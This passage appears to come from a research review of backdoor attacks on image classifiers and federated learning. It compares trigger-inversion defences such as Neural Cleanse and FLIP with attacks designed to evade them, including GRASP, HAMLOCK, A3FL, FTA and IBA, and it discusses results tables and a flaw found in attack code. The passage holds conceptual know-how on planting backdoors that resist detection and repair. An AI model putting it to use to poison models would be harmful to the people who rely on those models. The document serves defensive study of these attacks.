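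The averages support Zhang and colleagues' finding that FLIP works against fixed patches, but FLIP failed completely against A3FL's learned patch in the same CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 tests. Clean accuracy barely changed on CIFAR-10 with uneven data and fell by 2 points on CIFAR-100. On Fashion-MNIST, with 30% of clients malicious, the average ASR fell from 99.93% to 1.19%.

The rounds with the highest attack success rate (ASR) are more worrying. On CIFAR-100 with evenly distributed data, a single round at 93.81% accounts for most of the average, and the other 19 rounds averaged about 0.6%. A model released after that round would have contained a working backdoor. Yan and colleagues do not explain these jumps. One possible cause is the random selection of clients, since about 6% of rounds would include three or more malicious clients.

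FLIP's advantage over server-side defences also depended on how evenly the data was distributed. With uneven data on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, ASR under FLAME averaged 93.39%, and Krum again achieved a low ASR only by cutting clean accuracy to 44.00%. With even data, ASR under FLAME averaged 3.47% and never exceeded 6.67% in the last 20 rounds, which was lower and steadier than under FLIP. Zhang and colleagues had been unable to include FLAME because its developers did not reply to questions about its setup.

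Yan and colleagues took their FLIP code from *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (2023), which introduces an attack that poisons only the few layers most responsible for a backdoor. They also tested FLIP against this attack. On CIFAR-10 with uneven data and ResNet-18, FLIP lowered the attack's average ASR from 91.29% to 8.60%, though ASR reached 36.89% in the worst round. FLIP does not inspect updates, so an attacker gains little from making them inconspicuous.

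FLIP did much worse without a central server. *DBA-DFL* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested it in decentralised federated learning, where each client averages its model with those of its neighbours, using methods such as Swift and DSGD. The test had 40 clients arranged in a ring, ten of them malicious, and covered three attacks. In the first, every attacker used the whole trigger. In the second, the attackers split the trigger into pieces and each trained on one. In the third, which the paper introduces, the attackers estimate how far apart they are and share out a full set of pieces within each group of nearby attackers.

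| Attack | Swift: ASR without and with FLIP | DSGD: ASR without and with FLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Split trigger | 65.6% → 43.1% | 71.2% → 67.9% |
| Whole trigger | 78.2% → 69.9% | 76.4% → 68.8% |
| Split within groups | 80.1% → 78.3% | 83.1% → 78.7% |

These triggers are still patches, so the kind of trigger cannot explain the poor results on its own. The ring probably matters, because each client averages directly with only two neighbours and the effect of an honest client's hardening weakens as it passes around the ring. The confidence threshold may also matter, since the ASR in Zhang and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 experiment was 52.47% without it. Liu, Xiao and colleagues do not mention the threshold, and they give no clean accuracy for the ring runs.

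It is also unclear how much splitting the trigger contributes to an attack's success. In *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) point out that earlier studies usually compared several attackers who each had a piece of the trigger with a single attacker who had all of it. In their own 875 federated training runs, Lian et al. varied the number of attackers and the splitting separately. Adding attackers raised the ASR by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 points, depending on the setting. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed it by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when the split and unsplit attacks were equally well tuned. The number of malicious clients per round is therefore likely to matter more than splitting in comparisons between tests of FLIP.

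Splitting a trigger changes what a search has to find. In Lian, Zeng and Wang's experiments, a model trained on pieces of the trigger typically responded to the most effective single piece 86% as often as to the whole trigger. For a model trained on the whole trigger, the figure was 19%. A model trained on pieces therefore has several partly working triggers, and a defence could suppress the full pattern but leave a piece active. In their repair test, Neural Cleanse suppressed single pieces along with the full trigger. But when the pieces were in the four corners of the image, the repaired model's ASR was 23 points higher than for a backdoor trained on the whole trigger. They list the decentralised study as the only test of FLIP against a split trigger, and that study measured only the full pattern.

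## Attack designs that patch inversion misses

A search for a mask and a pattern can miss a backdoor for several reasons. The mask may need to be too large to look suspicious, the trigger may work on too few images, gradient descent may never reach the trigger, or the inspected model may hold only part of the backdoor. Researchers have designed attacks around each of these weaknesses in centralised training, where one party trains the whole model. They most often test against Neural Cleanse, but a different search sometimes finds the backdoors that evade it, and ordinary retraining sometimes removes them.

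### Triggers that cover the whole image

Neural Cleanse detected the first WaNet networks, even though no patch can reproduce a warp. Nguyen and Tran had trained them in the usual way, on warped images with the target label. The networks had learned to respond to small pixel artefacts that warping leaves behind, which a mask and pattern can imitate. Nguyen and Tran then added images with other, randomly altered warps and kept their correct labels, so that the artefacts no longer predicted the target. The resulting CIFAR-10 network classified 93.55% of these images correctly, close to the 94.15% for unwarped images, and Neural Cleanse did not detect it. Tao and colleagues later detected all four released WaNet models using a patch search with a better objective, so even this training left some shortcuts that a patch could exploit.

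DFST, an attack that changes the visual style of the whole picture, is designed to prevent such shortcuts. According to *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), its training procedure keeps the network from picking up simple features. ABS can search for some image transformations as well as patches, but *Gradient Shaping* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) reports that its area under the ROC curve (AUC) against DFST on CIFAR-10 was 67.4%, little better than the 50% that guessing would give.

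Other attacks add a faint picture or noise pattern across the whole image. Blend, one of the earliest, mixes an image such as Hello Kitty into each photograph. A mask and pattern can represent this exactly, but the mask is large. Blending at one-tenth strength into a CIFAR-10 image requires a mask value of 0.1 at all 1,024 pixel positions. That gives a norm of 102.4, compared with 16 for a solid 4 × 4 square. If the clean labels need masks of about the same size, the outlier test won't flag the backdoor's target label.

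### A new trigger for every image

*Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020) presents two ways to vary the trigger. One draws each trigger at random from a preset distribution. The other trains a generator network together with the target model, so that the generator learns effective patterns while the model learns to respond to them. Variety alone does not defeat a search, because if any one pattern works on every image, the defender needs to find only that one. Neural Cleanse, for example, needed only one of nine squares to detect a backdoor.

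*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020) removes this weakness. Its generator produces a different pattern for each image. Training also includes correctly labelled images that carry another image's pattern, so a pattern made for a photograph of a dog should have no effect on a photograph of a lorry.

This undermines the sum in Neural Cleanse's objective, which rewards a pattern only if it works on nearly all the clean images. Suppose the defender has 1,000 images. The attacker's generator would produce one pattern for each, and if each pattern worked only on its own image, it would succeed 0.1% of the time. The search could still succeed if the network had learned an unintended shortcut, as it did with WaNet, but it would not recover one of the attacker's patterns. Xu and colleagues report that input-aware triggers and warps both evade Neural Cleanse, but that methods examining the network's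 internal features can detect them.

LIRA (Doan, Lao and colleagues, 2021) also trains a generator together with the classifier, but its generator produces faint noise that covers the whole image and differs from image to image. The trigger therefore violates both the small-area and the single-trigger assumptions.

### Triggers that work on only some images

With ten classes, trigger inversion normally searches for one pattern that converts images from all nine other classes to the target class. A trigger that turns only ships into cats works on just one of those nine, so Wang and colleagues search each pair of classes separately. SSDT, one of the attacks in Xu and colleagues' comparison, also restricts the source class, but its triggers differ from image to image, so there is no fixed pattern to find even when searching the right pair.

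LOTUS (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2024) also defeats the pairwise search. It divides the images of a source class into groups and gives each group its own trigger, which works only on that group. With four equal groups, each trigger would convert a quarter of the class, far below the 90% or 99% success rate that inversion methods usually require. A defender who knew the groups could search each one separately, but the class labels don't identify them.

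Composite triggers pose a different difficulty. They consist of ordinary image features, so a recovered mark that looks like part of an object could be the backdoor or a natural trigger. Zhu and colleagues found AUCs of 67.9% for Neural Cleanse and 70.1% for K-Arm against the composite attack on CIFAR-10. But they group this attack with the patch attacks and say they used two fixed patterns for that group, so these figures may be weak evidence of how well the defences detect combinations of natural features.

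Natural features can also draw the search away from a small, fixed trigger. Sun and colleagues show that Neural Cleanse reconstructed the target person's face instead of the trigger in some face-recognition models. They argue that a network spends far longer learning faces than learning a trigger, so the gradients favour the face. On this account, attacks such as CASSOCK and HCB worsen this problem by letting the trigger overlap with the source image's features. However, Wang and colleagues used the same method to recover small squares from two face recognisers, so face data alone does not make the search fail.

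### A trigger that gradient descent cannot reach

Gradient shaping (GRASP) changes how the model is trained, not the trigger. Zhu and colleagues observed that ordinary backdoors tolerate a lot of noise in the trigger, often more than the model's normal classifications tolerate in the features they depend on. This helps the defender, because a rough guess at the trigger already has some effect and gradient descent can improve on it. GRASP trains the model to give correct labels when the trigger is slightly altered, so only a very close match activates the backdoor.

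A curve with one variable shows why this matters. Suppose a single number $t$ between 0 and 1 describes the trigger, such as the brightness of one pixel, and the attacker's value is 0.6. Let the loss for the target label be

$$L(t)=\min\left(1,\ \frac{|t-0.6|}{r}\right)$$

The loss is zero when $t$ equals the true trigger, rises linearly to 1 as $t$ moves a distance $r$ away in either direction, and stays at 1 beyond that. Its graph is flat except for a V-shaped valley of width $2r$.

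With $r=0.3$, the valley runs from 0.3 to 0.9, so 60% of random starting points fall inside it. The slope there is about 3.3, so gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 moves about 0.033 per step, which is enough to get close to 0.6.

With $r=0.02$, the valley runs only from 0.58 to 0.62, so 4% of random starting points fall inside it. Most searches that start there also fail, because the slope is now 50 and the same step size moves the search by 0.5. From 0.61 it jumps to 0.11, where the curve is flat and no slope leads back to the valley. A smaller step size would prevent the jump but would not help the 96% of searches that start outside the valley. In a real network, the region outside is not flat but contains other valleys, including natural triggers, and the search is likely to settle in one of those.

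Zhu and colleagues call the width of the valley the trigger effective radius. They measure it as the smallest change to the trigger area of a triggered image that alters the model's prediction, averaged over many images. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, including WaNet and LIRA, differences in this radius accounted for 60% of the variation in how well Neural Cleanse detected them. This is a small sample on one dataset, and the attacks also differ in other ways.

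Zhu and colleagues' theory covers simpler cases. They prove that on a one-dimensional curve made of straight segments, gradient descent is more likely to reach the bottom of a wider valley. Their result for many dimensions assumes the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the slope is zero only at the lowest points. This rules out the higher valleys where real searches get stuck, so the result describes how fast a search reaches a lowest point, not whether it gets stuck before then. A further theorem shows that GRASP makes the model's output steeper near a triggered image, but they acknowledge that they could not derive the radius directly from the amount of noise.

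The table gives their detection AUCs on CIFAR-10 without and with GRASP. Pixel is Tao and colleagues' objective, which drops the mask. Adaptive-Blend is a variant of Blend that makes triggered images harder to distinguish inside the network. DEFEAT optimises a perturbation too faint for people to notice.

| Attack | Neural Cleanse | K-Arm | Pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 79.9% → 54.7% | 85.3% → 60.1% | 91.8% → 80.2% |
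| Adaptive-Blend | 67.1% → 54.2% | 68.2% → 57.2% | 76.9% → 62.8% |
| DEFEAT | 65.2% → 58.8% | 77.8% → 71.6% | 69.6% → 61.4% |

GRASP brings Neural Cleanse close to chance on all three attacks. Pixel still reached 80.2% on the patch, about what Neural Cleanse achieved without GRASP, so Zhu and colleagues go too far in concluding that GRASP defeats all known gradient-based inversion. On MNIST, Pixel's AUC was 83.9%. Without GRASP, patch searches detected DEFEAT's learned, non-patch triggers less well than the BadNets square, but K-Arm's 77.8% is well above chance.

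These numbers should be read with some caution. Zhu and colleagues describe two backdoored and two clean models for each combination of attack, dataset and network. That gives only four pairs of backdoored and clean models to compare, so every AUC should be a multiple of 12.5%, even with ties. The table includes other values, so it must draw on more models or on averaging that the paper does not explain.

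GRASP hindered repair even more than detection. On CIFAR-10, unlearning the trigger recovered by TABOR, a refinement of Neural Cleanse, lowered the ASR of a BadNets patch by 97.5 points but lowered GRASP's by only 1.5. The marks that the searches recovered from GRASP models worked almost as well on clean models, which suggests they were natural triggers. Slowing the search did not help much either, as Neural Cleanse's AUC was still only about 55% with a step size a tenth of the smallest normally used.

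An attacker cannot narrow the valley indefinitely, because once the backdoor tolerates less noise than ordinary classification does, a defender who controls training can suppress it by adding noise to the training images. Zhu and colleagues found that a narrow valley made the trigger only modestly more fragile in use. After the most severe change in brightness, the ASR was 69.2% with GRASP and 74.6% without it. After the most severe change in contrast, the ASR was higher with GRASP (13.6%) than without it (6.9%).

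DFBA, another attack with a patch trigger, is also hard for gradient descent to find. The attacker edits the finished weights so that one neuron in each layer carries the backdoor. In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) ran Neural Cleanse on DFBA models for four datasets, and it detected none of them. This is probably because the first neuron in the chain gives no output until the input closely matches the trigger, so small changes to a poor guess have no effect on the backdoor, as on the flat part of the curve. Concentrating the backdoor in so few neurons makes DFBA vulnerable to other defences. When Xu and colleagues removed neurons that are inactive on clean images and briefly retrained the model, the ASR fell from 100% to 0.03%.

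### Backdoors that need more than the model's weights

Amgain and colleagues' HAMLOCK attack splits the backdoor between the model and the chip that runs it. The trigger makes a few of the model's neurons unusually active but does not change the model's own output. A malicious circuit in the chip monitors those neurons and, when they become active, alters the output so that the target label has the highest score.

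The trigger is a 3 × 3 square, a type that Neural Cleanse finds most easily. Without the compromised hardware, the model gave the target label to at most 0.6% of triggered images from other classes, across MNIST, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With it, the ASR was 100% for the one-neuron version and between 93% and 100% for the three-neuron version. Neural Cleanse, the only inversion method tested, detected no HAMLOCK model in any of five trials per setting. Any search for an input change that alters the model's label will miss this backdoor, whatever the trigger's size or shape, because the trigger doesn't change the label that the model itself produces.

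Hardening fails for the same reason. The model already classifies triggered images correctly, so training on them with correct labels gives it nothing to unlearn. Even when Amgain and colleagues gave the defender images with the real trigger, fine-tuning left the one-neuron version at 100%.

A defender could instead test the model after installing it on the chip, where the square does change the label. Amgain and colleagues tried two methods that flag suspicious inputs from the whole device's outputs, and both performed at or near chance. They did not try an inversion method that needs only inputs and outputs, such as DeBackdoor. It might recover a simple square, but the circuit could also require a second condition, such as months of operation, before it acts.

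The attacker must control both the model's weights and a custom accelerator of the kind found in small devices. Amgain and colleagues exclude general-purpose processors and graphics chips. They base their claim that the circuit is undetectable on how little it adds to the chip's area and power use, and they did not run hardware tests.

*Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor triggered by a hardware fault instead of a pattern in the image. An attacker with physical access disturbs the chip with an electromagnetic pulse or a brief change in voltage, which alters values inside the network as it runs. The model has learned to respond to that particular disturbance. The input image is ordinary, so a search over images has no attacker's pattern to recover, though it might still find an image that produces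 similar internal values. Hommes and colleagues demonstrated the attack with MNIST and CIFAR-10 models on a common microcontroller. They also adapted existing detectors to find the backdoor, but the adapted detectors work only under strong assumptions about which faults the attacker can cause.

An architectural backdoor is hard to repair even if a search recovers its trigger, because the hidden branch survives retraining. Childress and colleagues cite an experiment by Langford and colleagues in which the owner reset all the weights and retrained on clean ImageNet data. The architectural backdoor still had an ASR of 96.2%, while the ASR of a BadNets backdoor fell below 2%.

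*Neural Architectural Backdoors* (2022) combines a malicious structure with input-aware triggers, on the grounds that defences easily detect a trigger shared by all inputs. Both features make trigger inversion harder. Inspecting the network's structure is a more direct defence but isn't reliable, since only 37% of the professional reviewers in Langford and colleagues' study noticed an added branch. In public model repositories, a commercial scanner has flagged structures that resemble such backdoors, but nobody has publicly shown that any of them can be activated.

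### The same defences against different triggers

Xu and colleagues tested 12 existing attacks and their own, Grond, against a common set of defences. Grond uses the same faint noise for every image. The attacker optimises this noise on a separate clean model to push images towards the target class, and poisons only images that already belong to that class. During training, the attacker repeatedly weakens the neurons that respond too strongly, which spreads the backdoor across the network.

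The table shows the ASR on CIFAR-10 after three repairs. Plain fine-tuning continues training on a few clean images. BTI-DBF recovers triggers with a generator and unlearns them. FT-SAM is a form of fine-tuning that reduces unusually large weights, and it needs no trigger.

| Attack | Trigger | No defence | Plain fine-tuning | BTI-DBF | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | fixed patch | 100% | 44.0% | 13.1% | 2.8% |
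| Blend | faint picture | 100% | 99.6% | 100% | 1.7% |
| WaNet | warp | 99.4% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| Input-aware | generated for each image | 97.1% | 2.2% | 1.6% | 2.9% |
| SSDT | generated, chosen source classes | 90.3% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| AdvDoor | learned noise | 100% | 68.7% | 100% | 1.2% |
| Narcissus | learned noise | 99.6% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 24.0% |
| Grond | learned noise | 98.0% | 94.3% | 99.0% | 80.1% |

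The attacks that least resemble a fixed pattern were the easiest to remove. The success rates of WaNet, the input-aware attack and SSDT all fell to 5% or less after the BTI-DBF repair, but plain fine-tuning did as well or nearly as well, so the recovered triggers may have contributed little. Xu and colleagues suggest that attacks which barely change the image need a few very responsive neurons, and that these are easy for a repair to target. The BadNets patch survived plain fine-tuning better than WaNet's warp did.

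Backdoors that use learned noise were much harder for BTI-DBF, the inversion-based repair, to remove. AdvDoor, Narcissus and Grond each kept an ASR of at least 98% after the repair. AdvDoor and Narcissus do not spread the backdoor across neurons as Grond does, so spreading cannot fully explain this. The noise itself may be the reason, since it imitates features of the target class. Replacing Grond's noise with random noise of the same strength gave an ASR of only 1.3%.

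A repair can also fail on a backdoor that a detector finds. In Abad and colleagues' tests, inversion-based detectors caught AdvDoor on CIFAR-100, but the BTI-DBF repair left its attack success rate at 100% on CIFAR-10. FT-SAM, a repair that does not search for a trigger, removed AdvDoor almost completely. It was much less effective on the larger images of a 200-class ImageNet subset, where it left attack success rates of 98.9% for AdvDoor, 83.4% for Narcissus and 95.1% for Grond.

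Some of these results depend heavily on the set-up. The BTI-DBF repair left Blend at 100% here, but Min and colleagues used the same method to bring a similar faint-noise backdoor on CIFAR-10 down to 0.0%, at least until they fine-tuned the model again. One result for one attack and one defence is therefore weak evidence about a whole kind of trigger. Evaluations that might resolve such conflicts are scarce, and Abad and colleagues found that none of the five attacks most often used to test defences dates from after 2021.

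In their work on Grond, Xu and colleagues also compared five inversion methods as detectors. They trained 60 backdoored models, 20 at each of three poisoning levels. FeatureRE, UNICORN and BTI-DBF are newer methods that can look for triggers other than patches.

| Method | Grond models detected, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 8 |
| TABOR | 7 |
| FeatureRE | 0 |
| UNICORN | 0 |
| BTI-DBF | 11 |

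The newer methods did not do consistently better than the old ones, and two of them did worse. This comparison includes no clean models or models with an ordinary patch trigger, so it does not show how often each method raises false alarms or whether it was working properly. The zero for UNICORN is especially hard to interpret because Xu and colleagues note that it tends to report every class as a target, even in clean models.

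The comparison also doesn't show which part of Grond defeats inversion. Xu and colleagues tested Grond without the step that spreads the backdoor, but only against FT-SAM and a pruning method. On one network, the ASR after FT-SAM was 2.4% without the step and 92.0% with it. Adding the step to WaNet and the input-aware attack made those attacks only slightly more resistant to pruning.

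## Learned triggers in federated learning, and whether they were tested against FLIP

Attackers also use generated noise and optimised patches as triggers in federated learning. They have an extra advantage there because the server sends its latest global model to the clients it picks each round, so a malicious client can keep adjusting its trigger to the model that honest clients are training. Several attacks published since FLIP do this. One of them, FTA, is said to evade FLIP, based on an argument rather than an experiment.

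### FTA: new noise for every image

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *FTA*, give each malicious client a small generator network. For an image $x$, the generator $g$ produces faint noise, which the client adds to the image:

$$x' = x + g(x),\qquad \lVert g(x)\rVert_2\le\epsilon$$

The L2 norm $\lVert g(x)\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the limit $\epsilon$ keeps the noise hard to see.

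When the server picks a malicious client, the client holds the global model fixed and trains the generator until the model gives the noisy images the target label. It then holds the generator fixed and trains the model on a mixture of clean and noisy images. The next time it takes part, it continues training the same generator on the new global model, so the trigger adapts to the model as it changes.

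FTA's noise moves an image's internal features towards those of the target class. Qiao and colleagues plotted the output of the last convolutional layer in two dimensions. Images with a pasted square formed a separate cluster, while images with FTA's noise overlapped with ordinary images of the target class. They argue that the network can therefore reuse its existing connections for that class, whereas a square requires new ones. This makes the malicious updates resemble honest ones. The generator's training objective has no separate term for features, so the overlap seems to be a by-product of searching for noise that already makes the model predict the target class.

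The experiments had 1,000 to 3,000 clients, one to three of them malicious. The ASR averaged above 97% across four image datasets, and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points. Qiao and colleagues then tested FTA against eight defences: norm clipping, FLAME, Multi-Krum, trimmed mean, RFA, SignSGD, FoolsGold and SparseFed. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was still above 99% with FLAME and 99.9% with trimmed mean. All eight defences run on the server and filter, limit or reweight updates, and FTA's resemblance to honest training helps it most against defences of this kind.

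FLIP was not one of the eight defences tested. Qiao and colleagues still write in their introduction that FTA "can naturally evade" trigger inversion defences such as FLIP. They argue in an appendix that FLIP deals only with static patches, while FTA makes a different trigger for each image. There they conclude more cautiously that FTA poses a challenge for FLIP's search.

The premise is correct, since Zhang and colleagues limited FLIP to patches. But a defence may still weaken attacks outside its threat model, even though it isn't claimed to stop them. In the same appendix, Qiao and colleagues also argue that FTA evades FLTrust, another defence they did not run. They had some indirect evidence for that claim from their result against FLAME, which compares the directions of updates in a similar way. They had no similar evidence for FLIP, because none of the eight defences they tested searches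 for triggers or trains on them with correct labels.

### IBA and Neural Cleanse

*IBA* (Nguyen et al., 2023) also uses a generator, but it limits the largest change to any single pixel value instead of the L2 norm. The choice of limit affects how easily a search might find the trigger.

A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values. If they run from 0 to 1, an L2 limit of 2 allows the generator to change every value by about 0.036, which nobody would notice, or to change four values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest alone, which is close to a tiny patch. A limit of 0.05 on each value allows the first change but not the second. Dung Nguyen and colleagues advise against the L2 norm because Neural Cleanse detects noise more easily when it is concentrated in a few places. FTA uses the L2 norm, so by their reasoning it is the easier of the two attacks for Neural Cleanse to detect.

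IBA was tested with a single malicious client that took part in every tenth round. With no defence, the attack success rate (ASR) was 87% on CIFAR-10, 99% on MNIST and 94% on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was still 83% after 250 rounds without the malicious client. Of six server-side defences, Krum did best on CIFAR-10, reducing the ASR to 27%.

The IBA paper also reports a Neural Cleanse test, in which IBA's backdoored models had a much lower anomaly index than those of DBA, an attack that splits a patch among several malicious clients. The paper states the detection rule backwards, as if an index below 2 indicated a backdoor, but the comparison still favours IBA because a lower index is less suspicious.

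This result concerns only detection. FLIP has no outlier test, and its honest clients harden the model against whatever triggers they find. Hardening could weaken IBA even if IBA passes the outlier test, so the result does not show how well FLIP would defend against it.

In their 2025 benchmark, Dao and colleagues found IBA even harder to stop. On CIFAR-10, it had an ASR of 100% against all six anomaly detectors and six of the seven robust averaging rules. The seventh rule, RLR, reduced the ASR to 61%. It reverses the server's step for any weight on which too few clients agree about the direction of change. Krum, one of the other six rules, had done much better in the original tests. One possible reason is that malicious clients took part about ten times as often in the benchmark.

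Dao and colleagues also observed an ASR of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before the attackers had poisoned the model. The generator had found noise that fooled a clean network, so these successes were adversarial examples, not backdoor effects. A final ASR of 100% therefore reflects both weaknesses the attacker planted and weaknesses the model already had, and a defence that removed only the planted weaknesses could still leave a high ASR.

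### A3FL and DPOT: optimised patches

A3FL and DPOT also learn their triggers, but both produce patches. A3FL keeps the patch's shape and position fixed and optimises its colours. As it does so, it trains a copy of the model to ignore the patch, then adjusts the patch to work on that copy. The aim is a trigger that survives unlearning, which is what FLIP's honest clients attempt.

Zhang, Gong and Reiter (2024), in *Concealing Backdoor Model Updates in Federated Learning by Trigger-Optimized Data Poisoning*, present DPOT, which also chooses which pixels to replace. The number of pixels is fixed, but they can form any shape in any position. In each round, DPOT looks for a patch that already makes the current global model give the target label. Training on images with such a patch hardly changes the weights, so the malicious client can train normally and still send an update that resembles an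 honest client's. With 5% of clients malicious, DPOT outperformed A3FL and two attacks with hand-chosen patches against nine defences, including RFA, FLAME and FoolsGold. Zhang, Gong and Reiter attribute the advantage over A3FL to the free choice of shape and position.

DPOT's search is close to FLIP's own. With the mask $m$ and pattern $d$ used earlier, the two problems are roughly

$$\text{DPOT:}\quad \min_{m,\,d}\ \sum_x \ell\big(y_t,f(x')\big)\quad\text{with a fixed number of replaced pixels}$$

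$$\text{FLIP:}\quad \min_{m,\,d}\ \sum_x \ell\big(y_t,f(x')\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

DPOT and FLIP both hold the same global model fixed and look for a few pixels that make it predict a chosen label. An honest client using FLIP might therefore find DPOT's patch, or another that exploits the same weakness. However, a network usually responds to many small patches, and the attacker needs only one that the honest clients missed.

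The table compares the triggers with three features of the fixed patches that FLIP was designed for.

| Attack | Pasted patch | Same for every image | Same from round to round |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets square | yes | yes | yes |
| A3FL | yes | yes | no |
| DPOT | yes | yes | no |
| IBA | no | no | no |
| FTA | no | no | no |

FLIP's search can represent an A3FL or DPOT trigger exactly, but timing is a problem. Honest clients search the model they receive at the start of a round, while the attacker may already be optimising a new patch for the same model. FTA and IBA triggers also change over time. More fundamentally, their noise differs from image to image, so no single mask and pattern can reproduce it.

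### An error in A3FL's code

In Yan and colleagues' tests, FLIP worked against a fixed patch but failed against A3FL. A3FL's training against unlearning, the changes from round to round, or both may explain the difference. The shape of the trigger cannot explain it, because both attacks used small patches.

A flaw in A3FL's official code could also explain Yan and colleagues' result. Dao and colleagues found that the code lets poisoned images take values from −2 to 2, although valid values in that set-up run from 0 to 1. A patch with values outside the valid range could not appear in a real photograph, and a search restricted to valid colours could not reproduce it. Such a patch might therefore defeat FLIP for a reason unrelated to optimisation. If Yan and colleagues used the uncorrected code, their result would overstate how badly FLIP handles learned patches.

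Dao and colleagues report that A3FL became significantly weaker after they corrected the error, but they give no before-and-after figures. In their benchmark, which presumably uses the corrected version, A3FL was still strong on colour photographs. With no defence, its ASR on CIFAR-10 was 96.9%, compared with 58.2% for a hand-chosen patch of the same size. On FEMNIST, which contains handwritten characters sorted by writer, its ASR was 60.1%, slightly below the hand-chosen patch's 65.2%. Dao and colleagues suggest that small grey images leave less room for optimisation.

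Dao and colleagues found a similar error in most of the attack code they examined, which added the trigger after normalising the image (rescaling its pixel values for the network). A real attacker can alter the image only before that step, so results from such code may not carry over to an attack on a working system.

The benchmark does not show how FLIP would do against the corrected A3FL. It classes FLIP as a client-side defence and includes a client type for such defences, but its main comparisons cover server-side defences. Dao and colleagues conclude that none of these is reliable against A3FL and IBA, partly because robust averaging does not make the model less sensitive to optimised triggers. Hardening is meant to reduce this sensitivity, at least for small patches, which is a reason to include FLIP in such a comparison.

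### Attacks with more flexible triggers

A later attack, *Venomancer* (Son Nguyen, Thinh Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), gives the generator both an image and a target class, so that the attacker can choose the class when using the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, all ten classes worked as targets, with an ASR of 100%. This would undermine Neural Cleanse's outlier test, which needs most labels to be clean. FLIP does not use that test, but its clients have time to harden only some of the 90 class pairs in each round.

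Son Nguyen and colleagues tested eight defences on CIFAR-10, none of which inverts triggers. (Their results table uses "NC" for norm clipping, although elsewhere it often stands for Neural Cleanse.) Seven of the defences left an ASR between 72% and 98%, and five of those seven left it higher than the 88% measured without a defence. The eighth, which adds random noise to the updates, reduced the ASR to 11% but also reduced clean accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing.

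Venomancer always produces the same noise for a given image and target class. *FLAT* (Tuan Nguyen, Doan and Wong, 2025) adds a random code to the generator's input, so one image can have many different triggers for the same target. Recovering one of these triggers would therefore be of little help to a defender in finding the others.

The paper's proof that these triggers must differ has an inequality the wrong way round. It assumes that the generator is Lipschitz in the random code, which means that a change in the code can change the noise by at most a fixed multiple of that change. This sets a maximum on how much the triggers differ, but no minimum. A generator that produced the same trigger for every code would satisfy the assumption. Any variety has to come from the training objective, which rewards the generator for producing different noise.

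In *SPA*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) have the malicious client train the model to bring the internal features of triggered images closer to those of the target class, rather than to link the trigger with a label. They also optimise the trigger by searching for noise near the edge of the region that those features occupy. They report that the backdoor still worked after 1,000 rounds without a malicious client, whereas conventional backdoors typically last 100 to 200 rounds. The reviews of federated defences in *FLAT* and *SPA* do not mention trigger inversion.

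*Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) presents a semantics-aware attack on federated learning. A semantic trigger is a meaningful feature of the scene, like the green paint in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' car example. FLIP's search cannot easily represent such a trigger because its mask selects the same pixels in every image. A mask that covers a car in one image would miss a car in a different position in another.

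### What researchers have tested

The next table lists the results that bear on trigger inversion. DBA-DFL is Liu, Xiao and colleagues' study of decentralised federated learning.

| Attack | Trigger | Inversion defence tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTA | noise generated for each image | none | – |
| Venomancer | noise generated for each image and target | none | – |
| IBA | noise generated for each image | Neural Cleanse, detection only | much lower anomaly index than DBA |
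| A3FL | optimised patch | FLIP, by Yan and colleagues | FLIP failed |
| DBA-DFL | patch split among attackers | FLIP, without a central server | ASR of 43–79% remained |
| Corner split | patch split across the image corners | Neural Cleanse, with repair | ASR of 58% remained |

The table's only results for FLIP are for patch triggers. No direct test of FLIP against a non-patch trigger, whether learned or chosen by hand, is known, although one may exist. Tests of FLIP are rare even for patches. Lian, Zeng and Wang searched the literature up to November 2026 for attacks that coordinate several malicious clients, and analysed 19 studies. They list only one, DBA-DFL, as tested against FLIP.

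### A patch split across the corners

The last row of the table comes from Lian, Zeng and Wang's own experiments, which show that patches can differ greatly in how well they survive inversion. Their trigger was four short bars. In one version of the attack, each of four malicious clients trained on all four bars, and in the other, each trained on a single bar. The researchers ran both versions with the bars close together and with one bar in each corner of the image.

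After 100 rounds of honest training on CIFAR-10, the split trigger's ASR was 9.6 points lower than the whole trigger's when the bars were close together. With the bars in the corners, the split trigger's ASR was 16.6 points higher. For attackers who trained on the whole trigger, moving the bars apart raised the ASR by only 2.3 points.

They then repaired some of the CIFAR-10 models with Neural Cleanse, using 100 clean images. In the corner layout, the split backdoor still had an ASR of 58.4% after repair, compared with 35.4% for the whole one. The split version had started 7.1 points ahead, so the repair explains only part of the 23.0-point gap. The split version was ahead after repair in all five runs, but its lead ranged from 13.0 to 47.7 points, so the average is imprecise. The repairs in these tests also lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 to 9.6 points.

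Lian, Zeng and Wang do not know whether the cause is the distance between the bars or only their position in the corners. A model trained on separate bars responds to several partial triggers, so one search may not capture all of them. Wang and colleagues needed three rounds of search and repair to remove nine separate squares, and repeated rounds might help here too. FLIP repeats its search throughout training, but nobody appears to have tried FLIP on the corner layout.

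The result matters for FLIP because the bars are small, fixed, pasted triggers, which fall within FLIP's stated scope. A defence that works against one square may still fail against other triggers that a mask and pattern can represent.

### Would FLIP weaken a generated trigger?

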